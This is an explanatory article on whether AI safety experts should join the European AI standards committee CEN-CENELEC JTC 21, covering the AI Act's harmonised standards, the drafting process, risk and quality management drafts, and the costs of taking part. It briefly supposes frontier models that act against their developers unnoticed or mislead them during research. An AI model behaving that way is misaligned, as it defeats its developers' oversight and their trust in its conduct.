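# Joining CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 to work on AI safety: the case for and against

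## What harmonised standards are and how JTC 21 writes them

CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes European technical standards for artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Most of the committee's current work supports the EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and puts detailed duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or body that develops a system and places it on the EU market. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure, or if it is part of a product covered by EU safety law. The Act already applies in part and, after amendments in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October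 2026.

Some people in AI safety argue that safety experts should join the committee's work. Their argument has three premises:

1. The standards decide, in practice, how companies meet their duties under the AI Act.
2. The standards bear on the risks that safety experts care about.
3. An outside expert can improve the standards at a reasonable cost.

All three conditions have to hold. An expert has spent the time badly if companies can safely ignore the clause they worked on, if it covers a harm that safety researchers do not worry about, or if two years of arguing change nothing. To judge this, a reader needs to know how the EU makes standards and what legal force it gives them.

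### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products under what is called the New Approach. They write only "essential requirements" into the law, meaning the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described this history in its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into AI standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support such a law.

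For example, EU regulations limit how much energy a supermarket's refrigerated display cabinets may use. In September 2024, the European Commission adopted a decision on a harmonised standard for these cabinets, which officials call "refrigerating appliances with a direct sales function". If a manufacturer follows the standard, the authorities presume that its cabinets meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can instead demonstrate compliance another way, but then it has to defend its own method.

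Lawyers call this benefit the presumption of conformity. The European Commission tells companies that it shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that it falls short. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the presumption comes from the Commission's citation of the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows an uncited standard gets no presumption. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so each harmonised standard has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to provisions of the law.

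The AI Act leaves a lot for standards to fill in. Under Article 9, for example, a provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in an overview of the process on a website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, ask to whom it must be acceptable. A standard could specify this, as well as how to estimate the remaining risk. Providers may still work from the legal text without a standard, with help from lawyers and industry guides.

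If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission also proposed changes to the wider system in October 2026, which would cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and let other standards organisations contribute.

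### Who does what

The Commission orders the standards and later decides whether to cite them, but it does not draft them. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were non-voting observers in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

CEN and CENELEC run the procedure, and the national standards bodies vote. In each national body, a mirror committee follows JTC 21 and decides the country's comments and votes. Companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society groups can join this committee, usually for a fee. The national bodies also appoint the experts who draft the text in JTC 21's working groups. Although appointed by a national body and often paid by an employer, these experts serve "in a personal capacity" under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026). Under a code of conduct, they should work for the benefit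 of Europe as a whole, even against the preferences of whoever pays for their salary and travel.

Four EU-funded bodies have a separate route into JTC 21: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small firms. People in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after an annex to the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation (the AI Act has an unrelated Annex III). They cannot vote, but they can send experts to working groups and hold posts there. SBS leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

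### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through six steps. The first is the standardisation request, a formal order in which the Commission sets out what the standards must cover and by when. The Commission writes it after consulting the standards organisations and the Annex III organisations, so anyone who wants the standards to cover a new subject has to persuade the Commission at this point. Representatives of the EU governments must approve the request. CEN and CENELEC can then refuse it, although Pouget and colleagues report that standards organisations usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which each national body has a delegate, make the decision. Since July 2023, EU law has reserved such decisions for the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway),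 according to CEN-CENELEC (2023).

The next stage is drafting, when a single expert can most directly influence the wording. The working group decides by consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". One stubborn expert therefore cannot veto a draft, although a whole industry or a bloc of countries nearly can. The group's convenor judges whether consensus exists, and the chair of JTC 21 judges again before the draft moves on. If consensus is impossible, the committee can decide by simple majority, with one vote per country.

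The Commission has no vote at this stage, but the drafters have reason to listen to it because it will later decide whether to cite the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. European committees normally build on international standards where they can, but the Commission judged the existing one for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. This was partly because ISO/IEC 42001 treats "risk" differently.

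A complete draft goes to enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks for an extension beforehand. The national bodies open the text to comments from anyone, member or not, and cast a first vote. The Greek national body, for instance, put the draft quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), on its website. The comments often contradict each other, and the working group accepts them, rejects them or looks for a compromise. Sometimes it drops the disputed passage, and Pouget and colleagues warn that the standard may then no longer cover everything in the request.

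A country whose comments the group rejects can vote against the final text, so its comments carry more weight than a private person's. The committee can also rewrite the draft and hold a second enquiry. If that shows no consensus either, the committee has to abandon the project or consider publishing the text as a lesser type of document.

The formal vote takes eight weeks. By now it is too late to improve anything: national bodies can approve, reject or abstain, and they may not attach conditions. Apart from obvious editorial errors, only the Technical Board can allow a change, in exceptional cases, to prevent a deficient standard. Other comments wait for the next review, which may be as much as five years away. (The committee can even skip this vote, if the enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes. CEN therefore advises national bodies to vote yes at enquiry only if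 they could live with the draft as it stands.)

For an ordinary standard, CEN requires 55 per cent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. CENELEC has its own weighted system, and each JTC 21 standard follows the rules of whichever organisation leads on it. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, when the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes of all members and, separately, those of members in the European Economic Area. If the European Economic Area members approve the standard, it passes. If they reject it but the full membership approves it, the committee and the Technical Boards look for an agreement, and the European Economic Area members make the final decision. Because Britain is outside the European Economic Area, a British expert can help draft a standard for the AI Act, but the British national body's vote can neither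 secure nor block its approval.

The fifth step is publication, which does not change the text. The national bodies must then adopt the standard unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Last, the Commission assesses the published standard against the request and the Act. For other laws it has often hired consultants, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff, who follow a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the requirements are clear and the tests reproducible. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, but it can decline to cite the standard, and without citation there is no presumption of conformity. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. EN 18286, the quality management standard,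 was the first to complete all six steps, with a citation that took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

### JTC 21 and its assignment

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act and almost two years before the committee had a formal request to work on. CEN-CENELEC state that the Danish national body provides the secretariat. The secretariat keeps the procedure moving and has no vote.

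The committee has five working groups. Working Group 1 is a strategic advisory group and hosts a task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads and which tries to bring in people from outside industry. SBS leads Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the Act). Working Group 3 deals with engineering, and Working Group 4 with foundational and societal aspects. Working Group 5 works on cybersecurity with ETSI (the third European standards organisation) and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

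In May 2025, JTC 21 had about 200 experts participating directly, from about 25 countries, and more than 1,000 at national level, according to Hallensleben, its chair at the time, in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025). The secretariat's slides from that September, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), mention only "more than 20 countries" and add that many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

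The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final. It replaced that request in June 2025 with one that follows the Act's final wording, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The ten subjects stayed the same:

| Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
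| Record keeping through logs | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Several items on this broad list, such as robustness and human oversight, share their names with research topics in AI safety, but the request narrows their scope. It covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the design and development of a high-risk system in view of its intended purpose. The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", by which the Commission means accepted good practice and not necessarily research "still in an experimental stage". Much AI safety research is at that stage, so an expert who wants a standard to require a new technique would first have to convince the working group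 that the technique is mature.

The Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter that the standardisation request does not cover. These providers can show compliance through a Code of Practice, which JTC 21 does not write. The committee's standards affect such a model only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

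## How far the standards decide what the AI Act requires

Article 9 is a good test of whether the standards decide how companies meet the Act, because its central requirement is that the remaining risk be "acceptable", and neither it nor Article 8 specifies who judges this or how much risk is acceptable. The requirement applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole, and under Article 8 the judgement must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

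### What the draft risk management standard settles

In some fields a standard can set a numerical limit. Pouget and colleagues give the example of lead in food, where experts set a limit in parts per million and a laboratory tests a sample against it. They think similar limits are unlikely for high-risk AI, because the Act covers very different systems and the field has no long experience with them. A standard can still set out how to judge a system. It could require a team that knows both the technology and the field of use, explain when to consult the people affected, and list hazards that every provider has to check.

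JTC 21 attempts this in prEN 18228, its draft standard on risk management ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which went to enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, reproduces the scope statement and the opening pages. The draft specifies terminology, principles and a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, but does not cover risks to the company. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

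The process is fairly detailed. A provider starts from the system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including deliberate misuse and misuse that arises from interaction with other AI systems. It then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, tests the system and applies controls in an order of priority. It then evaluates the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the system as a whole. It keeps a file of all this and continues to collect information after the sale.

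| Question that Article 9 leaves open | What the May 2026 draft fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to whom? | The benchmark is "the current values of society" | What those values imply for its product |
| By what method? | A process for setting and updating objective criteria | The level of risk it will accept |
| Which hazards? | A process for finding them, with examples in a non-binding annex | Which hazards apply to its system |

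Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One accepts a gap of two percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, and the other accepts six. Both justify their criteria with evidence and document every step. The draft standard sets no maximum gap, so it gives no numerical basis for failing the second company. An authority could still argue that a six-point gap breaches Article 9 or discrimination law.

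The draft specifies which questions a provider must work through and record when making the most important judgement in Article 9, but leaves the answer to the provider. The text may change after the enquiry.

### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management systems, shows what a finished standard does in law. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it about three months later through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, and "primarily" for providers of high-risk ones.

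The presumption covers only the requirements listed in the table in the standard's Annex ZA. In the October 2025 draft that CEN-CENELEC sent to enquiry, the table listed all thirteen elements of a quality management system in Article 17(1), including a compliance strategy and incident reporting. It also listed the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, and Article 72, on monitoring after sale, although the final table reportedly leaves out Article 72.

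Two entries in the draft table limit what a company gains from following EN 18286. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include a risk management system, and the table lists this requirement as covered only if the company has one that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not provide such a system, so until the Commission cites a risk management standard, the company has to show for itself that its system complies. The table also marks Article 17(2), which lets providers scale their quality management to their size, as "not covered", so a small company gets no presumption that it has scaled down by the right amount.

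Following EN 18286 therefore does not prove that a system is accurate, robust or free of unlawful bias. An annex to the draft assigns those subjects to other standards, which were still in preparation at the time. A company with an excellent quality management system has shown that it has procedures for testing its product, but not that the product passes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard gives companies a clearer route to show conformity with Article 17, which is much easier to defend than its claim that the standard "changes everything".

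What a clause requires also depends on its verb. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the 2025 draft, a provider "shall" review the effectiveness of its quality management system against clear and measurable criteria. It "should" consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect, and it "can" set up a confidential channel for staff to report concerns. A company could therefore have followed that draft in full without setting up such a channel, although other laws may require one.

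### Why a company can follow the process and still cause harm

Both documents mostly regulate what a company does, and only indirectly how its AI system behaves. A company can carry out every step and still miss a hazard, which no later step will then deal with. It can badly underestimate a probability, which is easy to do for rare harms and new kinds of system. It can also set its criteria at a level that the people affected would reject. The company's documentation may be complete in all of these cases. It is much easier for an auditor to check that the company made and recorded a judgement than to check whether the judgement was good.

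Process standards are still useful despite this weakness. A company that has to write down its criteria is less free to decide afterwards that whatever it measured was fine. Authorities get records they can examine when something goes wrong. The draft of EN 18286 also includes steps for finding the cause of a failure and checking whether the same problem exists elsewhere, including in the company's other AI systems. A fixed number could also do harm if the experts chose it before anyone understood the technology well.

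The European Commission told the Ombudsman that, under its checklist for assessing standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The Commission cited EN 18286 even though it covers how a company runs itself, presumably because Article 17 requires a management system. The checklist could be a bigger obstacle for prEN 18228, because that draft lets providers choose their own acceptable level of risk.

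Some of JTC 21's other work deals more directly with outcomes. The list of planned standards in the EN 18286 draft includes methods for evaluating the accuracy of language-processing and computer vision systems. If two companies have to measure errors in the same way, an authority or a customer can compare their results, even if no standard sets a maximum error rate.

### Who else has a say

The standards are voluntary. Large AI developers have the most resources to defend their own methods, and some may prefer doing so to changing how they already work. The presumption of conformity is attractive to most other companies. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main users of harmonised standards are private organisations looking for legal certainty.

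The Act's inspection system also encourages providers to use harmonised standards. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, assess their own systems before sale. No outside body confirms that they have read the law correctly, so a cited standard is the obvious checklist. The incentive is stronger for the biometric systems on the list, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by using harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirms in its recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) that this option remains open when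 the product contains a high-risk AI system.

Self-assessment makes the standards more influential, but it also weakens them as a safeguard. If a provider applies a standard carelessly, an authority may find out only after the system is in use.

The same amendment gives some companies ways to avoid using the standards. It lets all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only the very smallest could do before. The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. Meeting the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. These exceptions are significant, especially for small firms, but most of the Act's requirements for listed uses such as hiring remain in place.

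Another objection is that the Commission has the last word, because it assesses every standard before citing it. Under its checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the law. In theory, JTC 21 therefore supplies methods and has no say over what the Act means, but in practice the two are hard to separate. A text that tells providers to measure acceptable risk against society's current values already interprets the law to some extent. The Commission can refuse to cite such a text, and its observers can warn the drafters early, but somebody in the working group still has to write a better one. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry into the Commission's oversight ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration.

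If the European Commission wrote its own technical rules, called common specifications, it would take the drafting away from JTC 21, and an expert's hours in a working group might count for little. But the Commission treated this as a fallback in its reply to the Ombudsman, and said it might issue guidance to fill gaps while JTC 21 finished. The citation of EN 18286 suggests that the ordinary route works, at least for quality management. Common specifications are more likely to replace JTC 21's standards on subjects where the committee cannot agree or produces something too vague to cite.

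A standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only while the Official Journal lists it, so formal objections from the European Parliament or a member state matter to them. Politicians can use these objections to challenge a standard that falls short of the law, but not to write its replacement.

Finally, the courts interpret the Act, and they can find that a company broke it despite following a standard, because the presumption of conformity can be rebutted. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail and to check the final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the public interest justified disclosing the standards at issue because they form part of EU law. The rulings put the standards bodies under closer control, but they also confirm that a cited standard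 has legal weight. A court can correct a bad standard only once somebody brings a case, and by then many companies may have built their compliance around it.

These checks leave the standards with considerable influence over method but much less over the final legal answer. For a mid-sized company that sells a hiring tool and assesses it without outside help, the cited text will probably decide what its compliance staff do each day. A large developer with its own lawyers has more freedom. The European Union's legislators evidently think that companies depend on the standards, since they list the standards' late arrival among the reasons complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected.

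### Whether the standards reach frontier models

The second premise of the case for joining is that JTC 21's standards are relevant to the risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people in AI safety worry most about these risks, so influence over hiring tools may not be what they want. They fear, for instance, that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act against its developers' wishes without them noticing.

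On paper, the standards mostly do not decide what the Act requires of general-purpose models, because the European Commission's 2025 request for standards covers high-risk systems, while general-purpose models fall under the Code of Practice. This division could change. Article 53 of the Act lets model providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, and Pouget and colleagues note that the Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act. The new requests that the European Union called for in July 2026 are meant to help companies that must meet both the high-risk rules and a product law, such as makers of medical devices that contain AI. Neither those planned requests nor the 2025 request covers general-purpose models.

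Formal standards may also be a poor tool for governing frontier AI. Peter Cihon, a researcher on AI governance, argues that standards improve the weakest companies' practices more easily than they change those of the leaders. A committee that works by consensus tends to write down what most of its members can accept, which may be new to a careless company but routine at a leading laboratory. Researchers at Oxford argued in 2025 that formal standards bodies should leave frontier AI to others. The draft prEN 18228 supports this view because it follows the Commission's request in defining "state of the art" as accepted good practice. Techniques for testing frontier models can also change several times while a committee takes one draft to a vote.

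The best reply is that companies build powerful models into high-risk systems. A company that builds a hiring tool or a power grid controller from a large language model has to manage the risks of the whole system, including those from the model. prEN 18228 defines harm to include injury to groups of people as well as individuals, and disruption of critical infrastructure when it can injure people or interfere with their rights. The standard therefore covers a large accident caused by an unreliable model in a control room.

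Frontier developers may also sell such systems themselves. If the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise the system, with some exceptions. If the system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. The officials who oversee a frontier model would then also judge whether a product built on it meets the high-risk requirements, and harmonised standards would be an obvious reference for that judgment.

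This reply is limited because the high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. They cover hiring tools and grid controllers, for example, but not an ordinary chatbot that helps a user with a pathogen. A model that misleads its developers during internal research may never be part of a high-risk system. Risk management for a particular product would catch some weaknesses of the underlying model, but mostly those that show up in that product's use.

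Methods written for high-risk systems could still carry over to frontier models later, since standards borrow heavily from each other. The definition of a "risk management file" in prEN 18228 comes from the international standard for medical device risk management. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 copies its clause on documenting failures word for word from ISO/IEC 42001, although the Commission had judged that standard as a whole unsuitable for Article 17. Legislators also want the new product standards to build on the AI standards that the Commission has already cited. If the Commission ever asks for standards on general-purpose models, the drafters will probably start from JTC 21's vocabulary and procedures, and they could reuse a sound rule on foreseeable misuse or on judging overall risk. It is harder to see how this would help with a problem such as detecting deception by a model, where researchers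 would first have to develop a method reliable enough to standardise.

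## What safety experts can change and what joining costs

The third premise is that an outside expert can improve the standards at a reasonable cost. Cihon made an early version of this case in a 2019 white paper for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Cihon argued that companies racing to build advanced AI may neglect safety, and that international standards could spread good practice and build trust between rival developers. Standards bodies had already started working on AI, but the laboratories with the most advanced ambitions were not taking part. Cihon therefore encouraged people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, to contribute their expertise. The white paper was about international bodies and came out before the AI Act, which gave people who agreed with Cihon a specific committee to join.

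### The AI Standards Lab

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher and JTC 21 expert from the Netherlands, started the AI Standards Lab in March 2023 as a pilot at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on safety research in small teams. The Lab planned to review the research literature and rewrite it as "risk checklists" of the sources of a risk, the harm it can cause and the measures that reduce it. In early 2024 it advertised for two or three full-time analysts at $25 to $35 an hour. The foundation Good Ventures lists a $200,000 grant to the Lab, recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. At those wages, the grant would pay for roughly three to four years of one person's work, before overheads.

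Ready-made text is valuable to a drafting group. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies send in their internal policies, and whoever already has a policy can shape how the draft is framed. This account appears in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Lab's checklists were a way for safety researchers to offer ready-made text too.

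In spring 2024, JTC 21's risk management drafters planned an annex called the "Risk Catalogue", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Holtman wrote a style guide for contributors that committee members could share freely, so people outside JTC 21 could write text together and have a member submit it.

ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that, because of the deadline, the drafters had set the catalogue contributions aside to finish the main standard faster and planned to return to them as a separate project in 2026. Working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that text came from the Lab, or whether any of it remains in the hazard examples annexed to the May 2026 draft. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a technical report with a checklist for AI risk management among JTC 21's unfinished projects. If the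 catalogue ends up there, companies can learn from it, but a technical report gives no presumption of conformity.

The Lab's researchers have also published a long catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, which they put in the public domain so that any committee can copy it. More recently, the Lab and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, were among the many organisations behind the survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Some of the problems it covers persist because scientists disagree about the answer, and others because companies fail to apply methods that experts already accept. A JTC 21 expert can do much more about the second kind, since the standards have to reflect accepted good practice. For example, Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people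 could misuse their systems, and a standard can require them to do so.

### What happens when experts cannot agree

Holtman argues that a standards committee can always decide not to agree on a way to show that an AI system is safe enough. This answers the common objection that nobody knows how to verify the safety of a sufficiently powerful system. If the committee's experts accept no evidence-based method, the system cannot comply with the standard, and a company legally obliged to follow the standard could never sell it in the EU. Holtman thinks the most unpredictable systems are the easiest cases, because experts will soon agree that no test could clear them. If Holtman is right, a safety expert can achieve a lot by refusing to endorse a weak test, because disagreement leads to caution.

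However, the standards are voluntary. Holtman acknowledges that companies have other legal options but says these would not let them evade all expert scrutiny. This seems too optimistic for a hiring tool, because the provider assesses its own system, and its own staff may be the only experts who examine it before sale. The argument is stronger for biometric systems, where a provider that ignores the standards usually has to use an outside assessor.

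Pouget and colleagues, including Holtman, point out that a working group can also end a dispute by dropping the disputed passage. The provider then gets no presumption of conformity on that subject, but the standard doesn't stop it from selling the product. A determined expert may therefore do some good by stopping a bad test from getting official approval, but keeping a dangerous product off the market is a job for the authorities.

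### Who has worked on the drafts

SaferAI's head of standardisation, James Gealy, is co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. The job is influential because project leaders edit the draft, but the working group still has to agree to the text. SaferAI has no seat of its own in JTC 21. Its representatives attended the November 2025 plenary, a meeting of the whole committee, as members of national delegations.

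Some of Gealy's other work is closer to frontier AI, but it takes place at ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. Gealy edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) for large language models. Singapore proposed this standard, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for testing generative AI. Gealy also leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. ISO and IEC standards give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless JTC 21 adopts them and the Commission cites them.

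An expert who wanted to start a similar project in JTC 21 would have had to wait, because in September 2025 the Technical Board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.

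Trade unions and consumer groups have worked on the existing texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that an ETUC task force met in June 2025 to review the drafts on risk and quality management, then sent the working group consolidated comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC's experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. Neither account identifies a clause that changed as a result. The civil society experts Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed they were making a positive difference. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and wanted to see the votes first.

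The best evidence that one more competent drafter can make a difference is how few people write the standards. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. At the November 2025 plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and the group writing the dataset standard was still short of contributions.

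### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best documented dispute over content was about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An anonymous expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use the standard for the Act's quality management requirement.

The companies had a reasonable case. CEN and CENELEC have agreed with ISO and IEC to give priority to international work if it meets European legal and market needs. A company that sells in many countries would also rather follow one standard than two. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, and its editor, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, also edited the JTC 21 item.

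The main problem was how the standard defined "risk". ISO's general approach defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, its maker could, under the ISO approach, weigh that harm against the tool's revenue. Under the AI Act, the harm is itself the risk, and revenue does not offset it. The anonymous expert said the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Hallensleben, then the chair of JTC 21, also objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products.

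The Commission agreed with the critics and told Corporate Europe Observatory in writing that ISO's notion of risk did not fit the Act. JTC 21 had already noted in its internal dashboard from August 2024 that the standard "will not be harmonised" by the Commission. ETUC reprinted the dashboard in its September 2024 newsletter.

By then JTC 21 had approved a separate European project on quality management. The drafters agreed to work line by line, following the international text except where the Act required something else. The committee also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

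The separate project became EN 18286. Smith, listed on JTC 21's dashboard as the standard's editor, calls it a "home-grown European Standard" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft had an annex that matched its clauses to those of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which JTC 21 later put to a vote for direct adoption. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, but JTC 21 expected EN 18286 to be the one that supports the Act.

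The Commission deserves most of the credit for this outcome. The companies' plan depended on the Commission citing ISO/IEC 42001, which it would not do. The Commission's research centre had concluded in 2023 that international work did not fully match the Act. Experts in the committees still mattered. According to the anonymous expert, nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level until it came up in JTC 21, and somebody then had to write the replacement. But the published accounts do not show that the objectors came from AI safety or civil society.

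So experts can beat large companies when the Act clearly supports their position and the Commission is prepared to refuse to cite a standard. They have less to appeal to where the Act is vague, for instance on how much risk is acceptable.

### How to join

ANEC publishes a guide for civil society groups that want to take part. The usual route goes through a national standards body:

1. Join the body's mirror committee on AI, usually for a fee.
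2. Ask the body to nominate you to a JTC 21 working group or to the national delegation, which attends the committee's plenaries.
3. Get access to the working documents and comment on the current draft.
4. Propose wording and defend it in the meetings where the group settles comments.
5. Argue for your position in the mirror committee before the country votes.

Membership of a national body can also give experts access to the ISO and IEC committees, which is useful for those who care more about testing language models than about software used in hiring.

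There are several ways to contribute with less commitment, or without a national body:

| Route | What an expert can do | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror committee and working group | Draft, comment and influence the country's vote | Fee, regular meetings, travel |
| Liaison organisation | Read drafts, attend and submit text, without a vote | The organisation has to qualify first |
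| Text sent through a JTC 21 member | Propose wording | No part in the discussion that follows |
| Comment at enquiry | Object to a complete draft and suggest changes | Late in the process |

### Fees, time and confidentiality

National bodies set their own membership fees, so an expert should first ask for the current figure. The fee can matter to a small non-profit or a self-funded expert, even if it is negligible for a multinational.

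Time is usually the larger expense. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts for their work or, by default, for travel. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, says that gathering all the feedback while taking an active part in meetings is "a full-time job". In 2024 the trustworthiness group planned meetings in Paris, Rome and Brussels within four months. Plenaries last several days, although people could also attend the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger online, according to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter. An expert who gives one day a week for two years works about 740 hours. At the AI Standards Lab's rates, that comes to $18,000 to $26,000 before travel, and an experienced safety researcher could earn much more elsewhere.

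Newcomers can also lose months at the start. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. In that time, a newcomer could miss a whole round of drafting while colleagues with twenty years' experience in standardisation continue the work.

Experts may not reveal ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts, so researchers who join will have little to publish and no easy way to show a funder what their work achieved. Experts also have a duty to work for Europe's common benefit. A foundation can pay for an expert's time, but it should not expect the expert to argue for its position regardless of the evidence.

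Some funding is available. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, supports individual experts. Its *Bruno Banelli* describes one at a Croatian company who works on the risk management standard. The European AI & Society Fund paid for an ANEC task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who received training and met officials from the Commission's AI Office. ANEC also suggests asking national ministries and private foundations for money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has proposed a permanent, funded hub to help civil society take part, so that each organisation would not have to find its own grant.

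### Commenting at enquiry, and useful skills

The enquiry is the obvious choice for someone who can spare only a few days, because it is open to non-members. Some countries close their consultation before the European one ends, so commenters may have less time than the European deadline suggests. The text can also cost money. DIN lists the English draft of the risk management standard from €173.40.

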